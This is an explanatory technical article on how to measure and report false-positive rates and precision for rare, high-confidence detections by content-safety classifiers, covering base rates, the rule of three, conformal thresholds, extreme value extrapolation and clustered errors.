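# Reporting False-Positive Rates for Rare, High-Confidence Detections in Safety Classifiers

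## Scores, thresholds and false positives

A safety classifier is a model that gives content or behaviour a score for how likely it is to be harmful. Companies run these classifiers on chatbot conversations, uploaded images and user accounts to detect harms such as harassment, child sexual abuse and planned attacks. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags every case whose score reaches it. A flag on a harmless case is a false positive. Operators usually reserve their most serious responses, such as closing an account or going to the police, for the cases that look most certain. Those cases are so few that a classifier can have a very low overall error rate and still be wrong about most of them.

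### From score to flag

OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service for checking text and images, returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen harm categories. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. That score is reasonable for the image, but it isn't evidence that anyone intends harm.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters for Gemini models that produce two numbers per category, one for how probable the harm is and one for how severe. The filters sort each number into one of four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and the developer picks the level at which blocking starts. One code sample tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter gives the reply a harassment probability of 0.72, which counts as medium, and blocks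 it because the sample uses the strictest setting. If the developer had chosen to block only "high" content, the filter would have let the same reply through.

A score of 0.99 can be read as a 99% probability of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the observed share of harmful cases. Only testing can show whether they do. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes an earlier line from OpenAI's documentation saying that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current documentation describes each score as the model's confidence and adds that rules built on the scores may need recalibration when OpenAI upgrades the model.

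### Why graver actions wait for higher scores

When a classifier wrongly blocks a reply, the user has to try again. Wrongly closing an account does much more harm, and wrongly sending the police does more still, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence before taking those steps. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks that identifier from all future GPT-5 requests after a high-confidence policy violation, and it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

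The score is seldom the only evidence, though. When ChatGPT detects attempts to find or generate sexual material involving children, it removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Account closure or a report to the police requires repeated violations, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. For violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems handle only the first step. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, decide whether to ban the user, and pass a small subset of cases to deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Its *CSAM guidance* (child sexual abuse material) similarly recommends that outside developers whose products have greater exposure to risk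 use human review for high-confidence or high-severity signals.

The classifier's errors still matter when humans review its detections, because reviewers mostly see what the classifier sends them. Very few cases reach the last stage, referral to law enforcement. OpenAI made just over 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline to compare them with.

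### Four rates

Every case is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass. A flag is called a true flag if the case is harmful and a false flag if it is harmless. Four rates can be calculated from the number of cases with each outcome.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful cases ÷ all cases |
| False-positive rate | false flags ÷ all harmless cases |
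| Recall | true flags ÷ all harmful cases |
| Precision | true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags) |

Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, and precision is also called positive predictive value. In statistics, the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus precision, is called the false discovery rate.

Most confusion about false positives comes from mixing up denominators. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, and nearly all harmless cases go unreviewed. One minus precision is the share of flags that are wrong. People loosely call both the "false-positive rate", although the two can differ by a factor of many thousands. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that human reviewers of production images confirmed 72% of flags from OpenAI's new image classifier as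 previously unknown abuse material. That figure is a precision, and calculating the false-positive rate would also require the number of harmless images the classifier scanned.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate, but it also lowers recall, because some harmful cases fall below the new threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the language model Llama-3-8B to reason in writing before judging whether a text was safe. At a threshold of 0.5, averaged over nine test sets, it flagged 15.3% of harmless cases and 76.9% of harmful ones. When they raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of harmless cases, recall fell to 13.8%, partly because many errors had extreme scores. In one example, the model's probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% early in the reasoning to 99% by the end, an error that no practical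 threshold would remove.

### Ten million conversations

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. At 0.99, the false-positive rate is 0.001% and recall is 50%. The middle column below is the first column minus the third.

| | 0.5 and above | 0.5 up to 0.99 | 0.99 and above |
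|---|---|---|---|
| False flags (about) | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| True flags | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of harmless cases flagged | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.001% |
| Share of harmful cases flagged | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.4% | 33% |

At the strict threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless conversations. But 100 of its roughly 150 flags are wrong, so two thirds of the flags that look "99% certain" are false positives.

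This is the base-rate effect. The false-positive rate works on 9,999,900 harmless conversations and recall works on 100 harmful ones, so a tiny share of the first group can outnumber a large share of the second. With $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives the version that appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026):

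$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay fixed while $b$ shrinks towards zero, precision also goes to zero. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, doesn't reveal this drop. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of these conversations.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrest, uses the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which is how many times more likely a harmful case is to be flagged than a harmless one. For at least half the flags to be correct, this ratio must be at least $(1-b)/b$, where $b$ is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 99,999 at 1 in 100,000. The example classifier's ratio is 900 at the lower threshold and 50,000 at the higher one, which is about half of what it needs at a base rate of 1 in 100,000.

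Earlier work also describes this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions and argues that the field still has no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate entails. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates the problem with a medical comparison: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

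Test sets tend to obscure the effect because they usually contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on sets of this kind. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), precision was 95.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 18%. Across all six harm categories, Tuzhykov's cautious lower bounds on precision at that base rate run from 8% to 20%, compared with 96% to 100% on the balanced sets. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for detecting rare events, but warns that both can mislead when sampling has inflated the share of the rare class.

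### Above a threshold and inside a band

An error rate "at 0.5" normally covers every case scored from 0.5 to 1, while an error rate for a score band covers only the cases between two scores. In the example, the top score band contains the flags scored 0.99 or higher. This band should have its own error rate because the most serious actions are based on these flags.

The pooled figures are no substitute for separate figures for each band, because they almost entirely reflect the lower band, which holds 9,940 of the 10,090 flags. A reader who knew only the overall precision of 0.9% might dismiss the top flags as nearly all mistaken, although a third of them are right. Knowing only the overall false-positive rate of 0.1% might instead lead a reader to trust those flags too much.

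Two other classifiers could have the same totals above 0.5 as the original, 10,000 false flags and 90 true ones, and the same 50 true flags above 0.99. If one puts only 5 of its false flags above 0.99, its precision there is 91%. If the other puts 1,000 there, its precision in that band is under 5%. All three classifiers would still have an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% and an overall precision of 0.9%, so telling them apart requires counting the false flags above 0.99.

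The error rate for scores from 0.99 to 1 is still an average, and cases at 0.991 may be wrong far more often than cases at 0.9999. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) treats the threshold as something the operator can keep raising, but notes that precision can approach 100% only as the number of flags approaches zero.

### What counts as one case

All these rates depend on whether the unit is a message, a conversation or an account. Suppose the 10 million conversations contain 20 messages each and come from a million accounts with ten conversations each. If each of the 100 false flags in the top band comes from a single message in a different account, the classifier has wrongly flagged one message in two million, one conversation in 100,000 and one account in 10,000. An operator could publish any of the three as the false-positive rate, though the largest is 200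 times the smallest.

Precision also depends on whether we count conversations or accounts. If the 50 true flags come from ten offenders and the 100 false flags come from 100 other accounts, then 110 accounts have a top-band flag and 9% of them are harmful, compared with 33% of flagged conversations. If five crime novelists account for all 100 false flags instead, only 15 accounts have a flag, and two thirds of them belong to offenders. Clustered errors like these also affect how much confidence a count deserves.

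Published figures also depend on the unit counted. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Tuzhykov found a false-positive rate of 3.1% on conversations and 1.0% on single messages, though the texts differed in more than length. Counts of reports are even harder to convert to counts of users or images. OpenAI's child-safety figures for the first half of 2025 note that several reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material may concern the same user or image, and that one report may contain many images.

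Even when the unit is always the account, the base rate depends on the harm. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a classifier for abusive accounts of all kinds, where about 5% of accounts were abusive. Accounts connected with child sexual abuse offenders are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier for them needs much lower error rates to reach the same precision.

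### What a validation study is

A validation study measures how often a classifier is right, using cases labeled independently of it. The labels may come from a prepared test set, from people who review samples of live traffic, or from outside records such as appeals and police outcomes. Investigators can collect scores in shadow deployment, running the classifier on live traffic without letting it act, and use the labels to test whether the scores are calibrated. They can then calculate how large an error rate the counts still allow. Precision is easier to measure than recall. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that measuring precision means labeling a random sample of flags, while measuring recall means searching the mass of unflagged content for missed cases. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence on a mental-health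 chatbot: 20,000 real conversations, an automated judge, psychologists who reviewed cases that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and clinicians who read a random 600 conversations without knowing what either system had decided. The random sample was used to bound the rate of missed cases. In the ten-million example, a random sample of 600 would almost certainly contain no conversations from the top score band.

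## How many harmless cases a small error rate requires

A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless case in 100,000 will make no errors on most test sets. An error-free test only puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, and that limit depends on how many harmless cases the test contained. The calculations below assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong flag doesn't make another more likely. When errors share a cause, the same counts support weaker conclusions.

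### A test without errors

If the false-positive rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ harmless cases all pass is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $f$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A classifier with a false-positive rate above this bound would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson bound. They also call it exact because it is calculated directly from the binomial distribution.

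The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the bound is approximately $3/n$. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized this "rule of three" in 1983. Medical journals discussed it as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For a sample of 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

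Setting $3/n$ equal to 1 in 100,000 gives $n$ = 300,000. (The exact formula gives 299,572.) A test set of 5,000 harmless cases is large by most standards, but even if it produces no errors, the upper bound is 0.06%. At that rate, the ten-million-conversation example would have about 6,000 false flags. With 50 true flags in the top score band, precision would be below 1%.

The 3 in the rule applies to a one-sided 95% bound. It becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end, which raises the number to 3.7. A bound labeled only "95%" could therefore use either 3 or 3.7, a difference of almost a quarter.

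If the classifier makes errors on the test, the exact upper bound is the error rate at which it would make that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. Each error increases the number of harmless cases needed to show that the rate is below a given limit.

| Errors found | Upper bound (about) | Harmless cases needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 474,000 |
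| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 1,051,000 |

A good classifier can still fail a test that allows no errors. A classifier whose true rate is 1 in 100,000 makes three errors on average in 300,000 harmless cases, and has only a 5% chance of making none. With a true rate of 1 in a million, the chance of making no errors is still only 74%. So 300,000 is a minimum, and it's a realistic test size only for a classifier that is much better than the claim it has to support.

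Kaur applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs from AI models. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, fewer than the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench. But 520 clean trials give little evidence about whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, since they multiply the odds in favor of the higher rate by 0.77. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean trials can't cut those odds in half. These figures also assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use, which a larger sample doesn't ensure.

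### Reviewed flags

The same formula works for precision if $n$ counts reviewed flags instead of harmless cases. If reviewers check 60 random flags from the top score band and all of them are right, the upper bound on the share of wrong flags in that band is $1 - 0.05^{1/60}$, or about 4.9%.

Lowering that bound to 1% requires reviewing 299 flags and finding no errors. In the ten-million example, the top band produces only about 150 flags, so the operator would have to wait for roughly 20 million conversations to collect enough. Reviewing 60 flags is far less work than scoring 300,000 harmless cases, but it bounds the share of flags that are wrong, not the false-positive rate.

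A count of zero false positives is reliable only if the search for errors was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Similarly, reviewers who see the classifier's score and defer to it will find few errors.

### The error in a threshold set from data

The bounds so far apply to a threshold that the operator fixed before the test. But operators often score $N$ harmless cases first, rank the scores, and set the threshold at the $K$-th highest, aiming for a false-positive rate of about $K/N$. They can't then test the threshold on the same cases, because exactly $K-1$ of those cases score above it, however good or bad the classifier is.

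The threshold's true false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases happened to be in the sample. To see how much it varies, replace each harmless score with the share of all harmless cases that score higher. If the cases are independent and no scores tie, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores looks like. The highest score has the smallest share. So the $K$-th highest score has the $K$-th smallest share, and that share is the threshold's true false-positive rate $f$. It is at most $x$ exactly when at least $K$ of the $N$ shares are at most $x$:

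$$P(f \le x) = \sum_{j=K}^{N} \binom{N}{j} x^j (1-x)^{N-j}$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters $K$ and $N+1-K$, and its mean is $K/(N+1)$.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use this law to test whether a language model has memorized a passage. Their equivalent of harmless cases is 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the model's training cutoff. They aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so they set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. Over repeated samples, 95% of such thresholds have a true false-positive rate between 0.032% and 0.205%, and 44% have a rate above the intended 0.1%. The upper bound that holds for 95% of samples is 0.18%.

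Every later decision uses the same threshold and so shares its error. On ten million harmless conversations, a threshold at the low end of that range produces 3,200 false flags and one at the high end produces 20,500. More traffic brings the observed share of false flags closer to the threshold's true rate, but that rate may be twice the target. Cooper and colleagues cite a result that the outcomes for two harmless cases judged against the same threshold have a correlation of $1/(N+2)$. This correlation is negligible for a single pair, but over ten million cases it gives the number of false flags a standard deviation of about 4,500, compared with 100 for independent errors at a known rate of 0.1%.

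The standard deviation of the true rate, relative to its mean, shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{K}$. At $K = 5$ it is about 45% of the target rate. An operator who wants a rate of 1 in 100,000 with that precision needs 500,000 harmless scores. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the target requires $K = 100$, which means ten million scores.

In practice, tied scores and wrong labels can make the law inaccurate. In one setting, nearly 90% of the Wikipedia passages scored exactly zero, but these ties did no damage because the threshold was far above zero. If a safety classifier rounds its highest scores to 1.00, however, no threshold can separate those cases. As for wrong labels, Cooper and colleagues checked their 5,000 supposedly new passages and found that 12 contained older text the model could have trained on. Ten of the 12 were at the top of the ranking, and removing all 12 raised the estimated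 rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest threshold. Harmful cases mislabeled as harmless would likewise raise a safety classifier's threshold and lower its recall, while a sample of unusually easy harmless cases would leave the threshold too low.

A much cruder bound also appears in work on language models. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, describe a detector that learns what safe text looks like inside a language model and flags whatever is unusual. For setting its threshold on $m$ fresh safe cases, they use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality to prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false-positive rate exceeds the target by no more than

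$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With 5,000 cases and $\delta$ = 5%, this margin is 1.9 percentage points. A threshold aimed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is then guaranteed only to stay below 2.0%, although the Beta law gives 0.18% for the same sample. The inequality is valid, but it has to cover every threshold at once, including those in the middle of the score range, where the share of sampled cases above the threshold typically differs from the true share by 0.7 points. Near a rate of 0.1%, the typical difference is less than 0.05 points. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take 1.8 million safe cases, and shrinking it to 0.001 points would take 18 billion.

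### Thresholds with a certified limit

Some methods start from an error limit $\alpha$ and choose a threshold that is proven to meet it. Conformal methods use the ranking just described, with $K$ equal to $\alpha(N+1)$ rounded down, and flag only scores above the $K$-th highest. If a new harmless case comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top $K$ and is flagged is $K/(N+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

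This guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For $\alpha$ = 1 in 100,000, it requires 99,999 harmless cases, a third of what the rule of three requires. But the threshold is then the highest score in the sample, and its false-positive rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. With fewer cases, $K$ rounds down to zero and the threshold rule can't flag anything.

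Risk-control methods give a guarantee for the threshold chosen. One such method, Learn-then-Test, starts at the strictest threshold and works downwards. At each step it calculates the probability of seeing so few false flags if the true rate were at the limit $\alpha$. When that probability exceeds a chosen $\delta$, it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. With 5,000 harmless cases, $\alpha$ = 0.1% and $\delta$ = 5%, it allows one false flag in the sample, while the conformal rule allows four.

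Even a threshold with no false flags in the sample passes only if $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$. This is the same formula as for an error-free test, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 ($\alpha = 0.00001$) at 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) again requires about 300,000 harmless cases. If the sample is smaller, no threshold passes. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies such a procedure to the output of language models. It tries 200 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, and one possible result is "no certification". Such a grid is also too coarse for a top score band, because its last step goes from 0.995 to 1.

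Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, built software that scores video of gallbladder removals. Before placing the first clip, the surgeon should have a clear view of certain structures, and the software confirms the view when the score is high enough. Confirming an inadequate view is the equivalent of flagging a harmless case. The researchers used 700 videos to choose a threshold at which, with 90% confidence, the software would confirm at most 10% of inadequate views. On 300 new videos, it confirmed 7 of 238 inadequate views (2.9%, with an upper confidence bound of 5.5%).

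They also required the limit to hold within subgroups, because one group can have a much higher error rate than the overall average. The most important subgroup was the disputed videos, in which only one of three experts had judged the view adequate. An ordinary conformal threshold, set for a 10% average, wrongly confirmed 25 of the 238 inadequate videos, which is close to the target, but it confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed ones, or 21%. The certified threshold cut this to 2 of 39, though with so few videos the upper bound is still 15%. It also reduced the share of adequate views that the software confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. For a safety classifier, the nearest equivalent of a disputed video is probably a harmless case that reasonable reviewers would argue about, such as violent fiction written in the first person. A certified false-positive rate over all harmless traffic gives no assurance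 about those cases.

### Why a certified rate doesn't protect precision

The software in the surgical study stayed within its false-positive limit for inadequate views, yet 7 of its 15 confirmations on the new videos were wrong. The limit applies only to the false-positive rate, while precision also depends on the base rate and recall. High precision is harder to achieve in content moderation, where the base rate is usually well below the 21% of test videos that showed an adequate view.

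Xiang and colleagues also tried to certify the false discovery rate directly. On their 700 development videos, they could not certify any threshold at a rate of 30% or less with either of the two scoring models they tested. Part of the reason is the small number of confirmations. During development, the main model made 38 confirmations under the certified rule, and 8 of them (21%) were wrong. If the true share were 30%, a sample of 38 would still contain 8 or fewer errors about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out 30% with 90% confidence. A stricter threshold would produce fewer errors but also fewer confirmations to count.

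A certified limit on the false-positive rate can also remain valid when precision falls sharply. In the ten-million example, a third of the top-band flags are correct. If the number of harmful conversations dropped from 100 to 10, only 5% would be correct.

Limiting the share of wrong flags requires considering the whole batch of cases together, as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does. It gives each case a p-value, which here is the share of the combined ranking that scores at least as high. It then ranks the $J$ cases by p-value, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $r\delta/J$, and flags the $r$ cases with the smallest p-values. Cooper and colleagues cite a proof that this keeps the expected share of wrong flags below $\delta$ even when all the p-values come from one shared sample, provided the scores are continuous and the harmless cases are independent.

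The number of harmless cases is again the limit, because with $N$ of them in the reference sample, no p-value can be smaller than $1/(N+1)$. To flag 150 of ten million conversations and keep the expected share of wrong flags at 5%, the procedure needs p-values of 0.00000075 or less, which requires at least 1.3 million harmless cases. The classifier must also separate harmful cases from harmless ones well enough to produce p-values that small. The classifier in the running example doesn't, and no procedure for choosing a threshold can correct this.

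### Extrapolating beyond the highest score

All these rules use only the ranks of observed scores, so they fail when the error limit is far below $1/N$. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) show in *Extreme Binary Classification* that the confidence these rules can give that the limit is met then shrinks towards zero. For example, if the threshold is the highest of 5,000 harmless scores, there is less than a 5% chance that its actual false-positive rate is 0.001% or lower. Their paper is about missing almost no harmful cases, but the mathematics is the same with the classes swapped.

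To go further, an analyst has to assume something about the scores that nobody has seen yet. Extreme value theory, which engineers and climate scientists use to estimate floods worse than any on record, supplies an assumption with some mathematical support. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

$$P(S > t \mid S > u) \approx \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

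Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme scores are comparatively common. If it is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is negative, the scores have a maximum. The analyst estimates both parameters from the cases above $u$, then uses the fitted curve to find the threshold that matches the target rate. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) notes that analysts often apply the fitted model to values beyond the observed sample.

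Suppose 250 of 5,000 harmless cases score above 0.5. Because scores between 0 and 1 bunch up near 1, the analyst converts them to log-odds, $\ln(s/(1-s))$, so a score of 0.5 becomes $u = 0$. If the fit gives $\sigma = 1$ and $\xi = 0$, the highest score in the sample would be about 0.996. For a false-positive rate of 0.001%, only one in 5,000 of the cases above $u$ can reach the threshold, and the fitted curve puts that threshold at a score of 0.9998.

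The answer is very sensitive to $\xi$. With 250 cases above $u$, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.06, so the data are compatible with values from roughly −0.12 to 0.12. At the upper end, the true false-positive rate at 0.9998 would be about 0.015%, fifteen times the target, while at the lower end no harmless case would reach the threshold. That range doesn't account for the uncertainty in $\sigma$ or the possibility that the curve has the wrong form.

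Such fits can be wrong without any sign of a problem. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had four language models continue text from a standard set of prompts and scored the results with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise $\xi$ from 0.69 to 0.97, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot fits had all passed a goodness-of-fit test, so passing evidently doesn't show that an estimate is reliable when only 100 scores lie above $u$.

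Zhou also found that scores on the original 0-to-1 scale piled up just below 1, and that fits to them gave values of $\xi$ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean very heavy tails. On the log-odds scale, using only the top 1% of scores, the estimates for the four models fell between −0.18 and 0, and the fits passed their tests. Extrapolating from the original scale would therefore have relied on a curve with the wrong shape.

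Even a good fit near $u$ may fail further out. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) makes this point about extreme rainfall in climate simulations and proposes a check that compares the largest observed values with those the model predicts. The check can expose a bad extrapolation, but only as far out as there are observations. The guarantee that Gruffaz and colleagues prove assumes that the Pareto approximation becomes accurate quickly as $u$ rises. This holds for some distributions but not for the log-normal, and they describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026), which discusses alarm thresholds for monitoring systems, calls an extrapolated threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". The same seems true in a safety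 classifier, where such a threshold can be a sensible place to start but the operator still has to measure its error rate.

Extreme value theory's more basic assumption is that errors above the highest observed score have the same causes as errors below it. The method extends the trend in the observed scores, but errors with a new cause may not follow that trend. For example, the reasoning classifier gave a harmless input a score of 99% because its chain of reasoning went wrong, not because the input was borderline.

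Suppose one harmless conversation in 50,000 uses a role-playing template that the classifier always scores at 0.9999. A sample of 5,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such conversation, in which case the template doesn't affect the fitted curve. A threshold of 0.9998 would wrongly flag all of these conversations. Even if the extrapolation were perfect for all other traffic, the false-positive rate would be 0.003%, three times the target. A random sample of 300,000 harmless conversations would contain about six that use the template, and would have only a 1 in 400 chance of containing none.

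## Confidence limits when errors come in clusters

When one role-playing template causes two hundred false flags, those flags all repeat the same mistake. The bounds in the previous section assume independent errors, so when errors cluster like this, an error-free test is weaker evidence of a low false-positive rate than its sample size suggests.

### Shared causes

False positives can cluster by user, document type, language and model version. A crime novelist who asks a chatbot about poisons one day will probably ask about them again the next. Toxicology reports and trial transcripts contain the vocabulary of violence no matter who uploads them. A classifier trained mostly on English may misread an ordinary idiom in another language, and it will then misread it for every speaker who uses it. A new model version can shift the scores of all traffic on the same day.

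Measurements of live traffic have the same problem over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. Successive estimates are correlated because the mix of content shifts, the written policy changes, and the language model that labels the sample drifts. In many policy areas, changes in topic and labeling quality move the daily figure more than sampling error does. When labeling quality limits accuracy, a larger sample doesn't make the figure more trustworthy.

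Test sets contain clusters because of how they are built. Kaur points out that the prompts in red-team benchmarks come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases, so responses within a family tend to agree. Kaur also counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the model's previous reply.

### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

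A cluster is a group of conversations that the classifier is likely to misjudge together. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. Each harmless conversation has the value 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't, and ρ is the correlation between the values of two harmless conversations picked at random from the same cluster.

If one conversation in a cluster is falsely flagged, the chance that another conversation in the same cluster is also falsely flagged is $f + \rho(1-f)$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate. When $f$ is tiny, this is almost exactly ρ. With users as clusters and ρ = 0.2, a user with one false flag has about a 20% chance of another on any other conversation, whereas the chance for a conversation picked from all harmless traffic may be 1 in 100,000.

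Correlation makes the number of errors in a sample more variable. In a cluster of $m$ conversations, every conversation has $m-1$ partners, and each pair adds a covariance of $\rho f(1-f)$ to the variance of the total. The variance of the number of false flags is therefore

$$m f(1-f)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's examples with ρ = 0.1, the design effect rises from 1.9 for clusters of ten to 3.4 for clusters of 25. At 3.4, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of cases.

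The same expression covers correlation over time. Dobi and colleagues smooth their series with a seven-day average and multiply the average's variance by $1+2\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}(1-\ell/7)\rho_\ell$, where $\rho_\ell$ is the correlation between estimates $\ell$ days apart. If the correlation is $\rho$ at every distance, the factor is $1+6\rho$, the design effect for a cluster of seven days.

When clusters differ in size, $m$ should be the expected size of the cluster that a randomly chosen conversation belongs to. Heavy users can raise this value far above the average number of conversations per user. Suppose 3,000 users contribute 300,000 conversations, and 30 of them account for half. The average per user is 100, but the average cluster size over conversations is about 2,500. At ρ = 0.2, the design effect is therefore about 500 instead of 21.

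### Three thousand users and no errors

Suppose 3,000 users each contribute 100 harmless conversations, and the classifier flags none of the 300,000. Four calculations give 95% upper confidence bounds that differ by up to a factor of 100.

If errors are independent, the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 100,000.

At the other extreme, each user can count as one trial. None of the 3,000 users had a false flag, so the upper bound on the share of users who would have at least one in 100 conversations is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The false-positive rate per conversation can't be higher than that share, and the two are equal only if the classifier flags all or none of each user's conversations. This bound can be calculated without knowing ρ, but it assumes that users are independent of one another.

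With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The effective sample is therefore 300,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 14,400, and the bound is 3 ÷ 14,400, or 21 in 100,000.

The beta-binomial model also uses ρ, but it describes how errors are spread among users. Each user has a personal error rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean $f$, and the classifier's errors on that user's conversations are independent at that rate. Write $s = 1/\rho - 1$, which is 4 here. After $i$ clean conversations from a user, the chance that the next one is a false flag has dropped from $f$ to $sf/(s+i)$, because a clean record suggests that this user's rate is low. The chance that all $m$ conversations are clean is

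$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{sf}{s+i}\right) \approx \exp\left(-f\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{s}{s+i}\right)$$

Each term of the sum is the weight of one conversation as evidence. A user's first clean conversation counts fully, the second counts as 4/5 of an independent one, the fifth as half and the hundredth as 4/103. A user's 100 conversations together count as 13.5 independent ones. All 3,000 users provide about 40,600, and 3 ÷ 40,600 is 7.4 in 100,000.

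| Calculation | One user's 100 conversations count as | False flags per affected user | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.2 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Sample divided by design effect, ρ = 0.2 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 21 |
| One user, one trial | 1 | 100 | 100 |

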